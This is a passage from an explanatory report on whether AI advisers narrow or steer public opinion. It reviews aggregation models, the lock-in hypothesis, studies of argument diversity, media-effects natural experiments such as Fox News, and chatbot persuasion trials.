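Each person in their model starts with one independent and equally reliable piece of information about some quantity, such as the cost of a reactor. The best possible estimate is the average of all these pieces. No new evidence arrives after that. In each round, people average the beliefs of those they listen to, and an AI "aggregator" publishes its own estimate, which they mix in. If person i puts a weight of βᵢ on the aggregator, his new belief is

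(1 − βᵢ) × (the average belief of those he listens to) + βᵢ × (the aggregator's estimate)

The aggregator's estimate changes too:

new estimate = ρ × (old estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (a weighted average of people's current beliefs)

A low ρ means that the model updates quickly. The weights in the last term represent how much each group contributes to the model's training data. Everyone eventually agrees. The learning gap is the distance between this final belief and the best possible estimate.

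Acemoglu and colleagues then divide the population into a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own side. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and two people on the same side are ten times as likely to be connected as two people on opposite sides. Since everyone's information is equally good, the majority's information should have a weight of 67% in the final belief. Without an aggregator it gets 78%, because the minority hears more from the majority than its numbers justify. The table adds an aggregator whose training data gives the groups their fair weights of 67% and 33%. In the table, the groups count as agreeing once the gap between them is below 1% of its starting size.

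| Weight people put on the aggregator | Updating | Rounds to agreement | Majority's weight in the final belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 20 | 78% |
| 20% in both groups | Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 11 | 72% |
| 20% in both groups | Slow (ρ = 0.9) | 11 | 69% |
| 5% in the majority, 50% in the minority | Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 10 | 83% |
| 5% in the majority, 50% in the minority | Slow (ρ = 0.9) | 20 | 76% |

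When both groups rely on the aggregator equally, it nearly halves the time to agreement and brings the result closer to 67%. When the minority relies on it much more than the majority does, a fast-updating aggregator also halves the time, but the result is worse than with no aggregator. The minority has largely stopped passing on its own information and mostly receives the majority's current views from the aggregator. A slow aggregator keeps more of its first estimate, from before the majority's views had spread.

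The designers of an AI system won't know exactly how divided a society is or who will rely on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights would improve on having no aggregator for every pattern of reliance and across a range of social divisions. They prove that some range of weights does so when ρ is above a threshold, where updating is slow, and that no such range exists below it. The proof assumes that the groups are fairly segregated throughout, and it doesn't imply that fast updating always does harm, as the second row of the table shows.

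Adjusting the training data to favour one side can help or harm. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the result worse. Giving the minority more than half can help, but in the case they analyse, where people rely only lightly on the aggregator, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. In their model, using a separate aggregator for each topic, trained on the people with first-hand information about it, improves learning on every topic. Replacing these with one global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic.

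None of this is steering, because the aggregator has no position of its own. If everyone's original information had pointed the other way, the final belief would have too. Yet the groups agreed after 10 or 11 rounds whether the aggregator did better or worse than ordinary discussion. To tell these cases apart, the auditor would have to find out how often the adviser is retrained, whose writing it learns from and which groups rely on it most.

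## Does a narrowing range of opinion point to steering?

In the auditor's first survey, views on nuclear power ranged from strong opposition to strong support. Two years later, most people clustered around mild support. A biased adviser could have drawn them together, but so could good evidence, or ordinary discussion in which nobody learned anything new. Whether she sees any narrowing can also depend on how she measures it.

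### Three measures of spread

Suppose people answer on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). There are three common measures of opinion spread:

- Variance is the average squared distance from the mean answer.
- Entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of people who give answer k. It is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if people divide evenly among all the answers.
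- Average pairwise distance is how many points apart two randomly chosen people are, on average.

| Answers | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Average pairwise distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% at each of the five points | 2.00 | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Half at 1, half at 5 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Half at 3, half at 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% at 3, 5% at 1, 5% at 5 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

If a population moves from the first row to the second, entropy falls by more than half because only two answers remain. The other two measures rise because those two answers are as far apart as possible. If it moves from the third row to the fourth, variance rises while the others fall, because squaring the distances gives a lot of weight to the few people at the extremes. An auditor using only one measure might report either change as a narrowing or a widening, depending on the measure.

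To test for narrowing, the auditor needs graded answers or numerical estimates, because the variance of yes-or-no answers depends only on the share who say yes. If that share is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to 0.16 as support rises from 50% to 80%. If she treated this fall as further evidence of steering, she would be counting the rise in support twice.

### Why individual accuracy can mislead

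Suppose she also asks people what electricity from a new reactor will cost, and the true figure turns out to be $100 per megawatt-hour. The crowd's estimate is the average of all the answers. Each person's error is the crowd's error plus the distance between his answer and that average. When she squares these errors and averages them over everyone, the cross terms cancel, because the answers above the average balance those below it. This leaves a simple identity:

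squared crowd error = average squared individual error − variance

At first the answers average $100, which is correct, with a standard deviation of $20. The crowd's error is zero, so the average squared individual error equals the variance, 400. Two years later the answers average $110, with a standard deviation of $5. The squared crowd error is now 100 and the variance is 25, so the average squared individual error is 125. The typical individual error has fallen from $20 to about $11, but the crowd's average is now $10 too high.

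Individual accuracy improved only because people moved closer together. If everyone had moved toward the original average of 100 until the standard deviation was 5, individual error would have fallen by 375, the same amount as the variance. It fell by only 275 because the crowd's estimate became less accurate, which added 100 to the error. So a fall in individual error doesn't show that a group learned anything unless it is larger than the fall in variance.

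*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* gives an example of individual improvement. People in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing one another's. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 to 9.8 over the three rounds. People who move toward their group's average will usually improve like this even if the average gets no more accurate.

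### When influence narrows estimates without improving them

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 people answer factual questions five times each. Between rounds, some participants saw either the average of the others' answers or every answer, while a control group saw none. The researchers found that even mild influence made answers less diverse without reducing the crowd's error. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of answers. After their answers converged, people were more confident but no more accurate.

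The second of these matters most to anyone who uses the crowd as a guide. In the reactor example, if answers follow a bell curve, the middle half initially falls between about $87 and $113, and later between about $107 and $113. A minister who treated the later range as the plausible one would exclude the true figure.

Influence also makes a shared bias harder to notice. As *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains, people who learn what others think tend to move toward the more common answers, so a biased crowd's estimates bunch more tightly around the wrong value.

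But influence can also make group estimates more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control condition, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and worsened in the centralised ones. In the decentralised networks, people whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less, so the others' estimates moved toward the correct answer.

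Suppose the true value is 100. Half of a group starts with an estimate of 100 and the other half with 140, so the group average is 120. In each round, the accurate half moves 20% of the way to the group average and the other half moves 60% of the way. After one round the two halves are at 104 and 128, and the average has fallen to 116. Eventually everyone agrees on 110, which halves the average's original error, although nobody received any evidence except the others' answers.

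In a centralised network, one person's answer reaches everybody, so the group moves toward it whether or not it is accurate. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. An adviser that everyone consults is about as central as a source can be. But Becker and colleagues assigned the central position at random, whereas an AI adviser may know far more than its users. If it does, a centralised network could spread good information quickly.

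Others doubt that the network alone determines whether social influence helps or harms a crowd's estimate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) goes further and calls the question of whether influence helps or harms overall ill-defined, because in its model the answer depends directly on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. An auditor who knows only that opinion narrowed therefore can't tell whether the crowd's estimate got better or worse.

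### The lock-in hypothesis

An adviser that learns from its users, like the aggregator described earlier, may also narrow opinion. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models could keep repeating people's own beliefs back to them until one belief dominates and persists and its alternatives shrink or vanish, which the paper calls lock-in.

Their mathematical model has one language model and N − 1 people, who are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each round has three steps:

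1. Each person observes the quantity with some random error, and adds this to his private estimate.
2. The language model combines everyone's overall estimates and broadcasts the result. The weight it gives to each person's estimate is a.
3. Each person combines his private estimate with the broadcast, to which he gives a weight of h, as if it were independent evidence.

The mistake is in the last step. The broadcast already contains his own earlier view and everyone else's, so he counts the same observations again. The model then learns from his inflated confidence and broadcasts that too. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old information by

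(N − 1) × a × h

Everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth if this product is at most 1, but the probability of that is zero if it is above 1. At 1.1, an echo grows to about 117 times its original size after 50 round trips, while 50 rounds of fresh observations contain only 50 times as much information as one. Random errors in the early observations therefore eventually dominate. The population settled on a false value in all 15 simulated runs at 1.1. At 0.9 it approached the truth, and at exactly 1 it also tended toward the truth but became overconfident.

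With 100 people, the threshold is crossed when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that larger populations don't automatically cross it, because people may trust each member of a large group less. They also leave out things that could pull people back to the truth, such as fact-checking or a model that gets knowledge from elsewhere.

As with the aggregator, this isn't steering, because the final belief depends on the evidence, though almost entirely on the first evidence people happened to receive. Later observations can't correct it. An auditor would see opinions narrow and the crowd error persist, as she might also expect with a biased adviser.

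Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with language models in place of the equations. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people who started with different views on a contested question, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The views came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" and revised their views. They believed the authority was an expert, but it was the same model and only summarised what they had told it.

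On all four topics, views converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision to stay on the US Supreme Court, views started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The researchers report the same pattern in eight runs. Some simulated people switched sides, while others adopted more hedged versions of their view. The populations received no new evidence, so new evidence can't explain the narrowing. But all the simulated people were copies of one model, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's leanings or its tendency to agree with an authority.

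### What the chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over 12 months. They first removed 97,809 conversations that looked mostly like automated use. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in total, and an algorithm arranged them in a tree, with broad concepts near the root and specific ones at the tips. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

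Their main measure, lineage diversity, refines pairwise distance. It takes two concepts at random and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. On a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if two random concepts typically shared a branch of a thousand.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. The researchers suggest that people may have changed which tasks they gave each model, but don't think this explains the models' opposite trends in value-laden concepts.

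They also checked whether the trend in diversity changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which fits separate curves to the data before and after a date and tests whether the slope changes abruptly. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, shouldn't produce a sudden bend on that date. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates they could study. But at the last GPT-3.5 update, the entropy of topics turned upward (p = 0.06) while lineage diversity turned downward, so the result depended on the measure.

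A further analysis followed the heaviest 1% of users and adjusted for time, language, the user's identity and other factors. All six estimates of an update's effect on diversity were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

These results fit the feedback loop, but they also fit other explanations. A new version of a chatbot could change what people write to it by answering differently, even if it had learned nothing from them. The analysis also measured the range of concepts in people's messages, not their opinions. Someone who asks fifty questions about nuclear power would score low on that range, even if he asked because he was undecided. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet sure what caused the drops, and call for randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

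### Do models make fewer different arguments?

Other studies give people and models the same task and compare what they write. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates, and asked five models from different companies to answer the same questions. A language model then extracted each essay's main argument and compared it with others from the same debate. An argument counted as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other argument from the same group. The comparison used equal numbers of human and model arguments.

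By this standard, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In longer essays from *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. The models' supporting points also varied less. Among *New York Times* essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models gave essentially the same answer, that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers said anything close to that. The others wrote about subjects such as religious purification, hand-washing in medicine and the history of advertising.

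Asking for variety helped somewhat. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% and 82%. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched nothing in the human essays. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

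The human essays are probably more varied than ordinary opinion, because the *New York Times* invited the writers, and editors who commission a debate have good reason to look for people who disagree. The study also doesn't show what happens to readers. Still, it has a human comparison, which an influential earlier paper lacked.

In that paper, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" that threatens human creativity. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, comparing time to a river or to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. They found one dominant comparison, the river, in 80.5% of the answers, followed by many uncommon ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6%.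 So the answers were highly concentrated, but the two-group description was wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as convergent if their text embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are hardly ever that similar. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Two people who describe time in one sentence will produce similar text even if one writes about a glacier and the other about a pickpocket.

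Some convergence remained, since same-prompt pairs in the original paper exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither paper measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, not that it is unreal. The auditor needs the same kind of baseline for people's opinions.

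The choice of measure mattered here as well. Among 12 topics, time had the least varied answers when the researchers measured how close together a model's answers were. When they counted the independent directions in which the answers differed, time ranked 11th and 12th, among the most varied.

### Wording and substance

The studies of excess vocabulary described earlier showed that people's wording can converge, but their ideas need not converge too. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) separated the two by studying computer code, where it is easier to distinguish how someone wrote a program from what the program does. He analysed 61,565 programs submitted from 2019 to mid-2026 to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to build the best predictive model.

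Many of these programs include a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favored 42, after a joke in a novel by Douglas Adams. The share of seeds set to 42 was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release, and then rose about 0.9 points a month faster than that. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42.

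To measure broader convergence, Burtch compared programs within each competition by their literal text, such as variable names, and by embeddings designed to capture a program's purpose and approach. He tested both methods of comparison on artificial programs that combined five coding methods with five naming styles. The first grouped the programs by naming style and the second by coding method. After ChatGPT's release, the text of the submissions became more alike, with people increasingly loading data and naming variables in the same way. Their approaches, including their choice of machine-learning algorithms, showed no significant convergence.

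The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. The 95% interval for the monthly change in the average distance between approaches runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006. That range includes a decline as large as the one estimated for wording, −0.0017, though the two scales may not be comparable. Approaches were also somewhat more similar in competitions with more AI-written comments, an association about half as strong as the one for wording. But approaches showed no sign of narrowing on another measure, which counts the independent directions in which programs vary.

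Burtch suggests that people keep the choices they care about and delegate the rest. A Kaggle contestant names the algorithm he wants and lets the assistant pick the random seed. The same could be true of opinions. Someone who asks an adviser to write a letter against a new reactor has kept his position and delegated the wording and perhaps the arguments. If he asks whether to oppose the reactor, he has delegated the position too. But Kaggle rewards contestants for differing from their rivals, and few people have a similar reason to hold an unusual opinion about energy policy.

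### Shared and personal assistants

The amount of narrowing may also depend on whether everyone uses the same assistant. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this for writing style. Each author in the model mixes his preferred style with that of an assistant, and "conformity" is the weight he gives to the assistant. If everyone has the same conformity and uses the same assistant, the difference between any two authors eventually shrinks to

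(1 − conformity) × the difference between their preferred styles

With a conformity of 0.5, authors' styles are half as far apart as the styles they prefer, so the variance is a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Retraining the assistant on their writing changes the style they gather around but not the distances between them.

A personal assistant learns partly from its own user. If "personalisation" is the share of its feedback that comes from him rather than from everyone, the difference between two authors is multiplied by

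(1 − conformity) / (1 − personalisation × conformity)

When conformity is 0.5, this factor rises from 0.5 with no personalisation to 0.75 with two-thirds personalisation and 1 with full personalisation. In simulations with 100 authors, final diversity was about three times as high with full personalisation (0.171) as with none (0.057). These results concern only style, and their sizes depend on assumed values rather than data.

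Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people might narrow their range by choice. Standard prose is easier to read and may please reviewers, so each author has a reason to conform. An author's distinctive style also helps other authors' work stand out, but he has no reason to take this into account. In the model, authors who conform at all conform more than is best for the group whenever the others value standing out. This can happen even if the assistant favours no position.

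Conversely, steering needn't narrow opinion. If personal assistants moved every user's view of nuclear power up by 0.1, the spread would stay the same. A shared adviser may also leave the spread unchanged. In the simple version of the network model described earlier, suppose everyone hears a representative sample of the population. A person's final distance from the average is then λ times their starting distance, where λ is their stubbornness. The adviser's pull point and the strength of its edits don't affect this. With λ at 0.3, conversation alone would reduce a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.075, and adding the adviser would move the average toward its pull point without changing that spread. The adviser would reduce the spread only if people heard mostly from their own side, because its edits would then make the two sides sound more alike.

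So if the auditor finds no narrowing, she shouldn't take much comfort from it.

### When better reflection brings people together

People may also converge because an assistant helps them reason without steering them toward a view. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. For seven minutes before the discussion, some participants talked with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and had instructions to stay neutral. Others answered similar questions in writing by themselves, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

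Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, according to a language model that rated participants' messages for things like justification and respect for counterarguments. The gap between the two most extreme opinions in each group, measured on a seven-point scale, shrank during the discussion by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the written-reflection groups and 0.37 in the control groups.

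Yet people in the chatbot groups didn't change their minds more overall. From start to finish, individual opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points in the chatbot groups, 0.76 after written reflection and 0.79 in the control groups, with no significant differences. The direction of change didn't differ either. Chatbot users reconsidered more before the discussion and less during it.

The same total movement can narrow a group's range of opinion or leave it unchanged. Suppose three people start at 2, 4 and 6 on an opinion scale. If the outer two each move one point inward, the range falls from 4 to 2. If they both move one point up instead, the range stays at 4.

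Li and colleagues take the similar overall change as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. The similar direction of change is stronger evidence, since a biased chatbot should have pushed people toward one side of a policy. But they designed their chatbot to be neutral, and they note that the results don't apply to ordinary commercial models.

The extra narrowing may also be due to chance. The main text reports whether opinion narrowed in each condition, but not whether the amount of narrowing differed between conditions. The p-value for the control groups (0.008) implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the standard error for the chatbot groups was similar, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.20, so the observed difference of 0.19 is only about one standard error from zero. The trial gives better evidence that ordinary discussion narrows opinion,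 since opinion narrowed in the control groups, which had no AI system.

### Tests that separate the explanations

For questions that eventually get a definite answer, the auditor can check whether the crowd's error fell. She would collect numerical estimates of quantities such as reactor costs and construction times, then compare them with the actual figures once those are known. One improvement proves little, because an adviser with a fixed position may happen to be right. But if the crowd moved closer to the truth on 16 of 20 unrelated questions, that would be good evidence that the adviser generally informs people, because random pushes that were as likely to hurt as to help would do at least that well only about once in 170 tries. The evidence would be weaker for nuclear power if someone had a special reason to bias the adviser on that subject.

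She can also find out whether people's ideas converged or only their wording. She could ask people to explain their views, reduce each explanation to a list of claims, and compare the number of distinct claims with the number in an equal-sized sample from surveys done before the adviser. If only the wording has converged, the adviser has probably edited what people write without changing what they think. If the claims have converged too, she still has to explain why, since people who learned which arguments were bad would also make fewer different arguments.

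The most useful comparison may be with questions on which no new evidence arrived. Suppose the standard deviation of opinion on nuclear power fell from 0.25 to 0.15 over two years. If the spread on the other questions barely changed, news about reactors is a plausible explanation for the narrowing. If it also fell from 0.25 to 0.16, the news can explain only a small part of the narrowing.

However, even when no new evidence has appeared on a question, an adviser might narrow opinion by telling people something they didn't know but researchers had known for decades. Opinion also narrowed in the reflection trial's control groups without any outside news, so the auditor would need to know how much discussion narrowed opinion before people had advisers.

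She could reduce these problems by choosing claims that independent experts consider about as likely to be true as false. If people learn the state of the evidence on such a claim, their estimates should gather around 50%. If they gather around 80% instead, the evidence doesn't explain the result, but the influence of a popular politician or the adviser might. If the adviser is the cause, the people who used it most should have moved furthest.

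## Does opinion change that follows adviser use point to steering?

The auditor's surveys record how often people use an adviser, so she can split the rise in support for nuclear power by exposure. Suppose support rose from 50% to 88% among the 60% of adults who consult an adviser every week, and from 50% to 68% among everyone else. She then needs to know whether using the adviser caused the extra 20 points and, if it did, whether the adviser was teaching people or steering them. Media researchers have good methods for answering the first question, but these can't be used to answer the second, because a good teacher's pupils also change their minds more than other people do.

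### Why heavy users may differ anyway

In a US survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) points out that the channel may have persuaded its viewers, or Republicans may have chosen to watch it. The auditor has the same problem with the technology enthusiasts mentioned earlier, who may like both chatbots and reactors.

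Opinion change can also lead to adviser use. A woman who has recently come to support nuclear power may start using a chatbot to find arguments that will convince her brother. Or a third factor may cause both changes, as when a reactor builder moves into a town, hires people who favour nuclear power and gives them all an AI assistant.

Some people may let AI advisers fill in surveys for them, a problem that television didn't have. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes an AI agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect automated answers. If heavy users hand over their surveys more often, their recorded opinions will move toward the adviser's answers even if their actual opinions don't.

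### Designs that isolate the adviser's effect

The most reliable design is a lottery for access to the adviser. Some winners won't use it and some losers will get it elsewhere, but the auditor can correct for this. Suppose 60% of winners and 20% of losers use the adviser, and the winners' average opinion ends up 2 points higher than the losers' on a scale from 0 to 100. The lottery changed whether people used the adviser for only 40% of them, so the average effect of using it on that 40% was 2/0.4, or 5 points.

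In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and Widmer (2026) report a 2023 experiment of this kind that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. They found that switching to the algorithmic feed shifted people's political opinions. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effect.

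If the auditor can't run a lottery, she can look for places that got the adviser at different times for reasons unrelated to opinion. Suppose employers in some towns adopted it a year before employers elsewhere, and in that year support rose from 52% to 72% in the early towns and from 47% to 59% in the late ones. The early towns are her treated group. The late towns, where people had little or no exposure, are her comparison group, which she uses to estimate what would have happened without the adviser. She subtracts the late towns' 12-point rise from the early towns' 20-point rise and attributes the remaining 8 points to the adviser. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the towns to start at different levels of support, but it assumes that without the adviser, support would have changed by the same amount in both groups. She can partly check this by looking at whether support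 in the two groups moved together in earlier years.

Outages and bans allow the reverse test, which is whether opinions change when people lose access. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) estimates the effects of Brazil's 2024 ban on X by following politically engaged users before and after it, and finds that responses differed strongly by political side. A ban is also a political event, so it may change opinions by angering people as well as by cutting off a source. An outage avoids that problem, but it rarely lasts long enough to change opinions on energy policy.

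### The spread of Fox News

Fox News launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 about 20% of American towns with cable had it. Whether a town got the channel depended partly on when its cable company signed a contract. AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, offered Fox News in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia signed late and offered it in 7.5%.

DellaVigna and Kaplan used this accident to compare 9,256 towns in 28 states. They measured how much the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000. The channel had tended to enter larger markets and more Republican areas, so the result depended on which towns they compared.

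| Comparison | Effect of Fox News on Republican share (points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All towns, no adjustment | −0.25 | 0.37 |
| Adjusting for demographics | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Also adjusting for the size of the cable system | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Also comparing only within congressional districts | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Comparing within counties instead | 0.69 | 0.14 |

DellaVigna and Kaplan prefer the last two rows because, among similar neighbouring towns, those that got the channel had the same politics beforehand as those that didn't. They also ran a placebo test, looking for an effect in years when Fox News couldn't have caused one. Towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not moved toward the Republicans any faster than other towns between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996.

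Still, an earlier draft of the study found no effect. It covered fewer states, gave small towns as much weight as large ones, and included several hundred towns with doubtful data. The later choices seem reasonable, but the auditor should expect an effect of half a point to depend on choices like these.

The effect was small compared with the overall swing of about 3.5 points to the Republicans, but only some people in each town watched the channel. Allowing for this, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers who weren't already Republicans to vote Republican, depending mostly on how they count viewers. They also estimate that it gained the Republicans about 10,800 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

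They then asked whether viewers had learned to allow for the channel's bias. A rational viewer who doesn't know how biased a new channel is will attribute its praise of Bush partly to bias and partly to Bush's merits. As the bias becomes clear, he should discount the praise and the effect should fade. It hadn't faded by 2004, which suggests that viewers never fully allowed for the bias, although growth in the channel's audience may also have sustained the effect. The auditor could speed up this test by telling a random half of the adviser's users which way it leans. If their opinions then move back, they had thought the adviser was more impartial than it was.

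### Russia's Twitter campaign

Wide exposure can also produce no measurable change in opinion. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that about 32 million Americans could have seen the agency's posts. They matched repeated surveys of 1,496 people with the posts in their Twitter feeds, and found no measurable sign that people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their opinions more between April and the election.

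One study found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russian accounts and people's positions on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. One reason may be that exposure was very uneven. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of it, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, respondents also had an average of 106 posts a day from national news media in their feeds and 35 from politicians, compared with about four from the Russian accounts.

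Eady and colleagues stress that their estimates may not be causal, since nobody assigned the posts at random. For 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For the vote, they estimated a shift of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him. That interval includes an effect as large as that of Fox News, although the two studies measure exposure differently.

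Regularly using an AI adviser is probably more like watching Fox News than scrolling past a few tweets, because people ask for its answers and read them.

### Has anyone found a natural experiment on chatbots?

There seems to be no published natural experiment that compares the surveyed opinions of people who did and didn't get access to a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute says evidence is scarce on how people use chatbots in practice and how this affects their political beliefs. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all with one-off lab studies.

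The closest evidence is *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit's largest political forum. The researchers analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 authors. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. They scored how liberal or conservative a comment was by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress had favoured in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "gas prices".

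After the launch, liberal authors wrote more liberal comments and conservative authors more conservative ones. The average shift was enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side, yet the comments became less hostile. The growth in polarisation came mainly from occasional commenters, whose writing also showed more signs of AI help. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered. A model that agrees with whatever it is answering doesn't pull opinion toward a fixed point, so it can polarise a forum without steering it.

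The comparison group is the same forum a year earlier, not people without ChatGPT, so anything else that was new that winter could have contributed. Wang and colleagues ran several checks that make the 2022 midterm elections an unlikely explanation. It's also hard to tell which comments had AI help. Their detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although three quarters of the months they studied came before ChatGPT. They also measured what people posted, and someone who uses a chatbot to sharpen a comment may not have changed their beliefs.

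### What experiments show, and how long the effects last

Experiments on individuals show much more clearly that AI can change minds. Before the 2024 US election, researchers had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to 404 Media, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that these shifts were on a 100-point scale and that the conversations took about six minutes. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, many shifts were as large as 10 points.

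*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader who might be human or AI, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research, and randomly chosen members of the public moved them 4.7 points.

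Most of this effect faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. They hadn't preregistered this follow-up.

But people consult advisers repeatedly. If the effect faded at a steady rate, it lost about 17% each month. A much weaker adviser that moved someone by half a point every month would produce a lasting shift of just under 3 points, if the monthly shifts simply added up. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

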